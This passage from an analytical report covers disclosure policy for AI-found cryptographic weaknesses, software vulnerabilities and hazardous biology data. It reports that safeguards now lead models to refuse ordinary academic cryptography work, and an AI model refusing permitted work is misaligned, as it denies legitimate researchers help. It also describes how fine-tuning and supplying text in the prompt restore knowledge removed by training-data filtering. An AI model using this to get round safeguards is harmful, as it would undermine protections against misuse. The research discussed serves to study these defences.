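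The weaker assumption is that the two discoveries were independent. The two companies' researchers read the same papers and train models on much of the same text. "Separately" means that the companies didn't work together, but someone at one company may have heard a rumor about the other. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell which company was first or how far apart the discoveries were.

The joint statement also doesn't make clear whether the companies found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find it too. If they found different ones, keeping both secret still leaves others for a rival to find. Either way, secrecy is less useful than it would be after a single discovery. The companies appear to expect competition, since they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs."

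### What the companies published and what they withheld

| Finding | What it affects | Danger today | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | A candidate standard not yet in use | None to working systems | Full paper and code |
| Seven-round AES, July | A weakened form of a cipher in use everywhere | None to the full cipher | Full paper and the model's reasoning |
| Lattices, November | Post-quantum standards coming into use | No practical attack | Full papers, after private review |
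| Weaknesses announced in December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | "Not an immediate threat", in the companies' view | A statement that they exist |

Neither company has published a rule that explains these choices. A rule of withholding only weaknesses in algorithms that are in use would explain why Anthropic published the HAWK attack, but not why the lattice papers were published. A rule that allowed publication of anything without an immediate practical use would explain the first three decisions, but by the companies' own account it would also have allowed publication in the fourth case.

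A better-fitting rule would let a company withhold a finding if someone might plausibly turn it into a working attack before most people have replaced the algorithm. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the laboratories haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. By contrast, the lattice attack would need an enormously powerful quantum computer. This effect-based rule with a time limit would require companies to estimate how fast attacks will improve and how fast users will switch.

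Another possible rule depends on what defenders need. People choosing among signature schemes needed the details of the HAWK attack, and people setting key lengths for lattice systems needed the November papers. The remedy for the December findings is the same whatever the method. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the AI discoveries made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent without changing the steps. Withholding the method therefore harmed defenders relatively little, although they can't judge for themselves how quickly to act.

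The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so a simpler explanation may be that officials wanted the methods withheld. All three explanations fit the four cases, but an outside researcher can't use them to predict how the next finding would be handled. A usable rule would have to state how close to practical an attack must be before its method is withheld, who decides, and when the secrecy ends.

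### The reported pauses and the rules under consideration

Most of what the public knows about the government's role comes from people who spoke anonymously. A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two such sources, who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

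Other outlets gave similar accounts. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) credits The Information with first reporting OpenAI's pause and the New York Times with first reporting the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The outlets may have shared sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, well into its reported pause. Either the papers described earlier work or the pause didn't cover them.

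According to Reuters' two sources, the NSA is considering three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI.
- Commercial users of AI models would face limits on searching for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

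Some officials and executives have spoken openly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the ability to break encryption might be among the AI capabilities reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. The same day, the NSA denied wanting to slow technological progress and said it was working with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. Grubbs reports the NSA's statement with heavy sarcasm.

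Security clearances normally control who may receive secrets, but the reported proposal would also use them to control who may look for secrets. Ordinary classification doesn't cover private research, and Congress has never passed a born secret doctrine for mathematics. The government could still get much of what it wants if the few companies with the strongest models keep agreeing to its requests.

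On December 8, Anthropic announced in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* that customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security depends. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that the ban also applies to Anthropic's approved security partners. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code.

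Unlike the secrecy rules described earlier, this ban tries to stop customers from deriving a fact. A customer who tried to repeat Anthropic's July work on AES would probably be refused. The ban can't stop anyone from using another company's model, or an open-weight model on their own computer.

Anthropic expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. That is reassuring for the average customer, but the estimate doesn't measure the effect on cryptographers. If 0.01% of sessions involved cryptography research, the safeguards could interrupt nearly 60% of those sessions and still stay within Anthropic's estimate. The company has warned that the safeguards may block some legitimate work by mistake, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory.

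### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

Governments have kept mathematical discoveries secret before, sometimes for years. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA. From 1974, IBM and the NSA kept secret a powerful way of analyzing ciphers, which two Israeli researchers published only around 1990. Few people outside those organizations could do such work in the 1970s, but AI models are now making it much easier.

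The US government also tried to restrict cryptography research outside government. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms export rules. Researchers presented their work anyway. The following year, the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to bar George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from discussing an encryption device he had tried to patent. It lifted the order within months, after protests. In the early 1980s, academics accepted a voluntary arrangement for sending papers to the NSA before publication, but few took part and it fell out of use.

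In the 1990s, the government focused on controlling products that used strong encryption. Export rules treated them as weapons, but programs such as Phil Zimmermann's PGP still spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but did not charge him. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications while giving government agencies access to the keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, writes that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system and that the administration eventually abandoned it. After several court challenges to the export controls, the government relaxed them substantially in 2000.

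These failures are an imperfect guide to the present. The controls of the 1990s restricted a product that ordinary customers wanted, while the proposals of 2026 concern ways of breaking encryption, which few people need. Zimmermann could write a program at home, but only a few companies can train the strongest AI models, and the government can easily speak to all of them. New controls might therefore work better inside the United States than the old ones did, but researchers in other countries could still do the same mathematics.

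### The case for waiting

Replacing cryptography is slow, and the R Street Institute expects it to take months to years. Organizations must find every place they use it, set up new systems for issuing digital certificates, re-sign their software and update their devices, and some of these steps can't start until others finish. Owners of equipment with built-in cryptography may have to replace the hardware. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers require. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could start using them long before most defenders had replaced their cryptography.

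Even a fast migration would leave old messages exposed. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. If an adversary records a message in 2026 that has to stay private for ten years, and the method for breaking its encryption becomes public in 2031, the adversary can read the message five years too early, even if everyone has switched to new encryption by then. A software company can end an embargo once its customers have installed a fix, but no fix can protect messages that have already been recorded. This is a good reason to keep the methods secret for longer than the migration takes.

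Theft is another reason for caution. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A thief could use a finished result without having the model or computing power that produced it. Each new result gives spies more to steal, so a laboratory that pauses its research at least keeps the risk from growing.

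In the Reuters report, Altman said that deciding "who sees what when" is properly the government's job. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. The government knows things that a company doesn't, such as which military systems rely on a vulnerable algorithm and which weaknesses foreign agencies may already have found. Elected officials also have a better claim than company executives to decide how much risk the public should bear.

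That last point is weaker when the decisions are secret, because voters can't judge a policy they don't know about. VandeHei approves of the government's caution but compares its private scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

### A 90-day lead and a four-year migration

The value of waiting depends on how long others would take to find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' anonymous sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The table compares that lag with the migration dates Otto and Anthropic give, counting from the joint statement and assuming the last two deadlines fall at the end of the year.

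| Event | Date | Days after December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant | January 1, 2027 | 27 |
| The reported Chinese lag runs out | March 5, 2027 | 90 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems | By June 30, 2027 | 207 |
| Google's target | 2029 | 1,122 |
| US federal deadline, formerly 2035 | 2030 | 1,487 |

On these figures, a Chinese laboratory could match the American models almost four months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish their migration, and nearly four years before the federal deadline. The lag would have to be about sixteen times as long as reported for secrecy to last until the end of 2030. A Chinese laboratory may catch up even sooner, because the discoveries were made before December 5. If the relevant models already existed in October, when Anthropic reportedly paused, a 90-day lag would be over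 by the end of January.

The comparison is rough. The 90-day figure describes general ability, and Reuters got it from an anonymous source citing other people's estimates. A laboratory with an equally good model would still need to choose this problem and devote enough computing power to it. However, every laboratory in the world could learn from the December announcements that the problem was worth choosing.

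Waiting could be worthwhile even if the secret lasts only a few months, because a short delay would protect the systems that switch first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems before the rest, and other organizations could do the same. But a policy that relies on secrecy until 2030 would need much better evidence that foreign laboratories can't catch up.

### The case against stopping research

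Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The discoveries support this view. Two American companies found the weaknesses separately within the same few months, so foreign companies with comparable models have a reasonable chance of finding them too.

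Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination between AI laboratories and security agencies. But Goldwasser argues that slowing down discovery itself does not prevent adversaries from making similar findings. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field, though the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

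On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold their methods, and the pauses were a mistake. The companies come close to this position in their own statement, where they call testing models for cryptographic ability "best practice" and cite Goldwasser on the danger of slowing legitimate research. Only days later, Anthropic banned its customers from doing some of that research with Claude.

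Stopping research would also leave the replacements less thoroughly tested. The government wants everyone to move to post-quantum standards as fast as possible, but those standards have been tested for far less time than the algorithms they replace. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour. If American researchers can't use the best models to attack the new standards, a foreign government may be the first to find a serious flaw, after the world has come to depend on them. Anthropic's ban explicitly covers attacks on post-quantum standards.

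Defenders also need AI models for everyday work. Grubbs points out that engineers could use them to understand a newly discovered weakness, find affected systems and design a secure replacement. Some of Grubbs's colleagues say models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, leaving small firms and independent researchers without access. Grubbs also predicts that some cryptographers will leave for Europe or for secretive jobs in AI laboratories. The reports of refusals are early and anecdotal, and the other claims are predictions, but Anthropic has itself warned about blocking legitimate work, which makes the concern credible.

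Another problem with the proposal for a first look is that the NSA could either warn the people who rely on a weak algorithm or use the weakness to read foreign communications, which works best if nobody else knows. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed NSA efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence over a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. Companies and foreign governments have good reason to ask who would make sure the agency issued warnings.

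Pausing the work leaves less for an adversary to steal, but it mainly holds back defenders if foreign laboratories can derive the weaknesses themselves. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, which is about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. No public evidence settles whether theft or independent derivation is the greater danger, although the two separate discoveries make independent derivation more plausible.

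A compromise would be to let small, well-protected teams continue the research. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked for something like this, with further work limited to small teams cooperating with the agency. This would allow some testing to continue and reduce the risk of theft, but it would exclude most of the academic cryptographers who have traditionally found such flaws, as well as anyone who couldn't get a clearance.

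### Researchers barred from their own results

One of Reuters' sources said that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to see it. US AI companies employ specialists from all over the world. If the NSA's rules took effect, the companies would have to ask for exemptions or limit important research to American staff.

In an earlier case in 1987, the US government placed a secrecy order on a zero-knowledge method of proving one's identity. The method's three inventors worked in Israel and had already lectured on it publicly. Officials soon withdrew the order.

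A clearance system works best with people who agree to its conditions before they learn a secret. A researcher who discovers a weakness already knows it, even if the files are taken away. The government could prosecute an employee in California for repeating the result, but it would have much less power over one who had gone home to another country. Foreign cryptographers who expected to lose access to their own work would also have a strong reason not to bring their next idea to an American company.

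## Software flaws kept secret until they are fixed

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over a computer. People who find one usually tell only the program's makers until a fix is ready. Unlike a flaw in the mathematics of encryption, a mistake in code is often easy to repair. The secret only has to last until users have installed the repair, because the mistake is then of little use to an attacker. But anyone who can examine the program may find the same mistake, and AI models have made such examinations much cheaper.

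### How coordinated disclosure works

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and an embargo begins. The maintainers release a fix, called a patch, and the finder publishes the technical details later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, also allows 90 days for a fix. If the fix arrives on time, the team waits 30 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users can install it.

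The deadline puts pressure on makers who might otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired. It also accounts for the chance that someone else will find the flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery. An embargo is a holder-based rule that rests on an agreement, so it does not bind a criminal who finds the flaw independently. A 90-day embargo makes sense only if rediscovery usually takes longer than 90 days.

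In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw report within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) explains that the notice names the maker, the product and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, joined the trial. Such a notice reveals less than Google's announcement about its quantum circuits, because people already assume that a large program has undiscovered flaws.

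### Two estimates from 2017

Two groups tried to measure rediscovery in 2017, before language models could do this work. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The collection held more than 200 flaws, which were publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery, according to Defense Daily. Other people found about 5.7% of them within a year. Over 14 years, the longest period in the data, the share rose to only 40%, CyberScoop reported.

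*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, reports much higher rates. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, 15% to 20% of the flaws were each found independently by at least two people within a year. For Google's Android system, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

The difference comes partly from the data. RAND compared a private collection with flaws that later became public, so two spy agencies secretly holding the same flaw would not have counted as a match. Herr and colleagues used records of flaws in products such as Android and the Chrome browser, where many people look for flaws to earn the same rewards and duplicate reports are easy to see. Flaws collected for use in attacks may also be harder to find than the average bug. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides from a joint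 Black Hat talk, the two groups point out that the choice of time period matters too.

How often flaws are rediscovered mattered to governments because they sometimes keep flaws for spying instead of reporting them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw from the NSA's stockpile. Herr and colleagues, who found higher rediscovery rates, estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the US government had known about and kept secret.

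### How long a secret lasts

If other people find a flaw at a constant average rate λ, the probability that nobody else has found it after a time t is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

RAND's rate of 5.7% a year corresponds to a λ of about 0.059 per year. The table compares it with Android's rate and with a hypothetical rate of 50% a month, counting a month as 30 days.

| Chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Half-life |
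|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.6% | About 12 years |
| 20% in 90 days (Android) | 97% | 93% | 80% | About 9 months |
| 50% a month (hypothetical) | 72% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 month |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, a 90-day embargo almost always holds. If the rate is 50% a month, the embargo fails seven times out of eight, but a maintainer who releases a patch within two weeks still usually does so before anyone else finds the flaw.

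Gidney thought publicity could increase the number of searchers a hundredfold. If that also made λ a hundred times larger, then by the same formula a secret's chance of lasting 90 days would fall from 98.6% to about 24%.

The model's weak point is its constant rate, which doesn't fit RAND's own figures. At a steady 5.7% a year, others would have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years, but the actual share was 40%. A likely reason is that people find the easy flaws early and leave the hard ones.

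Rediscoveries also cluster. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. AI tools should make this more common, because people who run similar models on the same code tend to get similar results at about the same time, especially just after a better model comes out. Suppose a flaw faces RAND's rate of rediscovery for the first 60 days of its embargo, and then a new model raises the chance of rediscovery to 50% a month. The flaw's chance of going the full 90 days without being rediscovered falls from 98.6% to about 50%, and nothing in the first 60 days would have warned the maintainers.

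The formula also treats all finders alike, although an honest one will report the flaw and wait for a fix. If only a share q of finders would attack, the probability that no attacker has found the flaw is exp(−qλt). If the chance that someone finds the flaw is 50% a month and q is one in ten, that probability is 81% after 90 days. Nobody knows the value of q, because attackers don't report what they find.

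### Project Glasswing and the unfixed flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It didn't release the model to the public. Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave access to launch partners and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The company expected others to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to use the time before then.

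Limiting access this way keeps the rediscovery rate down for flaws that only the strongest models can find. At first, Anthropic also restricted what its partners could say about their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic dropped this restriction in May so partners could warn others about flaws.

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Companies that own their code could often repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

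Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower to fix flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in these projects. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, which leaves about 88% apparently unfixed. The true share may be somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports may also be mistaken, since 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an outside check.

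The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed and compared that with a total of 37,966. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that total as every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before any were checked. Of the flaws Anthropic actually reported, 4% were fixed by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's, so both counts support the complaint that fixes are lagging. VulnCheck also found that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

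Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic now also has a backlog. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had reached maintainers. Duplicates account for part of the gap, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

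A flaw in that queue leaves users worse off than one under embargo, because the maintainers don't know about it and can't repair it. The deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, and until then users are safe only if nobody else finds the flaw. Even a deadline may not force publication. In June, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past their 90-day deadlines.

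Other companies have joined the effort to clear the backlog. In June, about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched a shared response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The newsletter cites a VulnCheck estimate that clearing the existing findings at the current pace would take about 2.4 years.

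### Duplicate reports

Maintainers have begun to receive reports of the same flaw from several people at once. In April 2026, a thread on the oss-security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, discussed whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote there that independent groups using such models were reporting the same issue within the embargo period. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* states that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day." Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". Private reporting makes the duplication worse, because no reporter can see what the others have sent.

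An embargo on a set of Linux flaws known as Dirty Frag failed in May. Hyunwoo Kim had reported the flaws, which could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Another researcher independently reported one of them nine hours later. The embargo was supposed to last until May 12, but an unrelated third party broke it on May 7, before all the patches were ready, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, The Decoder reported. Accounts differ on whether the third party found the flaw independently or recognized it from a fix that Kim had already posted publicly. In either case, the flaw could become public without a leak from anyone who had agreed to keep it secret.

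These reports show that rediscovery within an embargo now happens regularly, but they don't give a value for λ. To estimate it, a project would have to publish how many of its flaws did and did not receive a second report within a given number of days. The 1,654 duplicates that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's records can't be used for this, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" there to mean that its own models found the same bug more than once. They do suggest that separate runs of similar models often find the same bug, although duplicates can also arise when one bug causes several different crashes.

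Duplicate discoveries are probably most common among flaws that cheap, widely available models can find. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, passed on a colleague's objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw with the same model means only that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. The objection is fair for a search that costs thousands of dollars, but much weaker for one that a hobbyist can repeat in an afternoon. Prices also tend to fall, which weakens the objection over time.

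### Shorter embargoes, or none

The Linux kernel project has gone furthest. Under its rules, anyone who finds a bug with AI must now treat it as public. For bugs that are still secret, the project may withhold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. People who report an AI-found bug must still withhold the reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and send it to maintainers only on request. In Bostrom's terms, the project accepts an idea hazard and tries to avoid a data hazard. According to the same document, AI tools can often write reproducers, so this precaution mainly slows down attackers who don't use AI.

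GNOME, which makes a desktop interface for Linux, called the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers (GNOME, 2026). It compromised by cutting its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 1. The new limit applies to every report, because people rarely say whether they used AI and reports made without it have become unusual. GNOME's security coordinator had also noticed that maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or didn't fix it at all. Publishing an unfixed flaw sometimes helped, because outside contributors then tried to repair it. The shorter deadline would therefore probably have suited GNOME even without AI.

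Anthropic will also shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

Makers of DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, have mostly changed how they release fixes. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) told users of its BIND server to expect more frequent updates because vulnerability reports were arriving at over ten times the historical rate. *Brace for Upgrades*, a joint presentation by DNS developers (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), put the share of valid BIND reports below 10%. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, told the mailing list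 that these developers seemed to agree with the kernel project that embargoes on AI-found flaws no longer served a purpose.

Stanley had considered publishing such reports as soon as they arrived. OpenStack's private process was so overloaded that people were already breaking embargoes by accident, and publishing would let many more people help. Some developers were also pasting secret reports into public chatbots to work faster. Colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid AI providers to learn from customers' prompts, and that new data took about six months to reach public models, longer than any OpenStack embargo. Stanley kept the 90-day maximum but continued to advise colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

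### Users who install fixes late

Publishing a flaw as soon as it is found exposes users while the maintainers are still writing the patch. If the patch takes two weeks to write and a hospital needs another 30 days to test and install it, immediate publication exposes the hospital for 44 days to anyone who reads the report. An embargo cuts this to 30 days if the flaw stays secret until the patch is released. But if an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the embargo, the hospital can be attacked without knowing that it should switch off the vulnerable feature.

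For most projects, this favors a short embargo over a 90-day one or none. Even at a rediscovery rate of 50% a month, a flaw has a 72% chance of staying secret for two weeks, the average time it took to patch a serious flaw in Anthropic's program. Keeping a flaw secret from day 30 to day 90 mainly helps maintainers who are slow but still working, and GNOME found hardly any of those. The kernel's rule makes more sense where duplicates arrive on the same day and many developers can write a fix. A small project with one overworked volunteer lacks those developers and has no comparable evidence of same-day duplicates.

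A shorter deadline does less for users who install patches late, because they remain exposed after the embargo ends. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and Project Zero's extra 30 days likewise give users time to install it. But an attacker can work out the flaw from the lines of code that the patch changed. The Decoder describes a case in which AI produced a working attack from a patch in 30 minutes. Against an attacker with such a tool, withholding the written explanation gives users almost no protection, and they remain at risk until they install the patch.

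Some maintainers respond by making the patch less conspicuous. Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel maintainer, described removing unneeded details from a fix's notes and releasing the fix promptly. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from people who package software for others, because they can't study every change and sometimes miss an important one. Greg KH (2026), another kernel maintainer, replied that a European Union law would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, so packagers could follow those reports instead. Not identifying a patch as a security fix may therefore delay its installation more than it delays an attack.

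The hardest case is old equipment that its makers no longer support. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes an article in which Melissa Hathaway warns of growing risks from such systems. They won't be patched, so there is no fix to wait for before disclosing a flaw. Their owners can limit the damage with measures that don't depend on a particular fix, such as stricter default settings and better logging, or they can disconnect the equipment and replace it.

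## Training models without hazardous biological data

Hazardous knowledge in biology can't be patched like a software flaw, and much of it is already in published papers that nobody can withdraw. Some AI developers therefore leave it out of their training data. This is a content-based rule because the developer excludes a document for what it says, even if it is public. The rule works only if the model can't infer what the excluded documents said.

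Developers of language models filter hazardous text out of their training data, and developers of biological models leave out the genetic sequences of some viruses. Both measures leave the original data public, so in 2026 a group of scientists proposed restricting access to the most hazardous data.

### Filtering text before training

Most leading AI companies do some basic safety filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Companies differ in what they remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work material, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

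The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text and the others on filtered versions.

The filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers built by having another language model pick out specialist words from papers on sensitive topics. The strict version drops any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. In the milder version, a second program checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. Even this two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

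O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which they didn't show the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each one.

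| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Two-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, options shown together | 42.97% | 35.37% | 35.25% |
| Hazardous knowledge, options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25.74% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions, and the filtered models did no better than that on the harder version. When they could compare the answer options, they kept about 10 of the unfiltered model's 18 points above chance. Some of those 10 points may come from test-taking tricks and some from ordinary biology that helps rule out wrong answers, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how many come from each. Filtering barely changed general knowledge, and the model with the two-stage filter scored slightly higher on it than the unfiltered one.

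These models were small by 2025 standards, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test. A larger model would learn more from the same remaining text, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and in earlier studies fine-tuning had undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. They also still lacked the removed knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, though the same fine-tuning quickly undid a safeguard added after training.

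O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make, and a hazardous dataset might take more expertise. The expense and the expertise needed would stop many amateurs but probably not a government.

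Supplying the missing text in the prompt is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then answered well, because filtering had removed facts but not reading comprehension. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. They point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. It could still help by explaining a difficult paper to a reader who couldn't follow it alone.

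Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of sensitive subjects. It made models worse at using information supplied in the prompt, and it worked well alongside filtering. But no tested combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the sensitive facts, store them in a separate database and give only trusted users access. The facts would then be back under a holder-based rule, which lists the people who may see them. Such a rule is impossible while the facts are spread through a model's weights.

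Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous data, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labeling of huge datasets as the method's critical challenge. Developers can instead steer sensitive knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training and delete those weights afterwards. Earlier work on this approach found that it could succeed even when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples, a rate at which filtering fails. Developers who plan for removal before training may therefore be able to remove knowledge that nobody can cleanly remove from a finished model.

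O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about the sensitive subjects. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they taught the models how the field's terms relate. As a precaution, the researchers did not release the text their filter had caught. Such a collection would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, much like the bibliography that censors removed from the Nth Country reports.

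### Leaving viruses out of genome models

Some AI models learn from DNA instead of words. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes one such model, Evo 2, which learned from 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, from every domain of life. Biologists can use it to predict the effects of a genetic change or to propose new sequences. According to NVIDIA, the model comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

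The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reports that the model performs poorly on the excluded sequences, and no better than chance on certain tasks. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that further training can partly restore the missing abilities.

Sequences are easier to exclude from training data than ideas because a database normally records which organism a sequence came from. A developer can therefore remove a whole category without judging each entry, whereas a sensitive idea may turn up in a lecture, a news story or an exam paper. Excluding a whole category leaves researchers studying vaccines or crop diseases with a less capable tool, even if most of the missing data would never have helped anyone do harm.

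### Grading data by what it could teach a model

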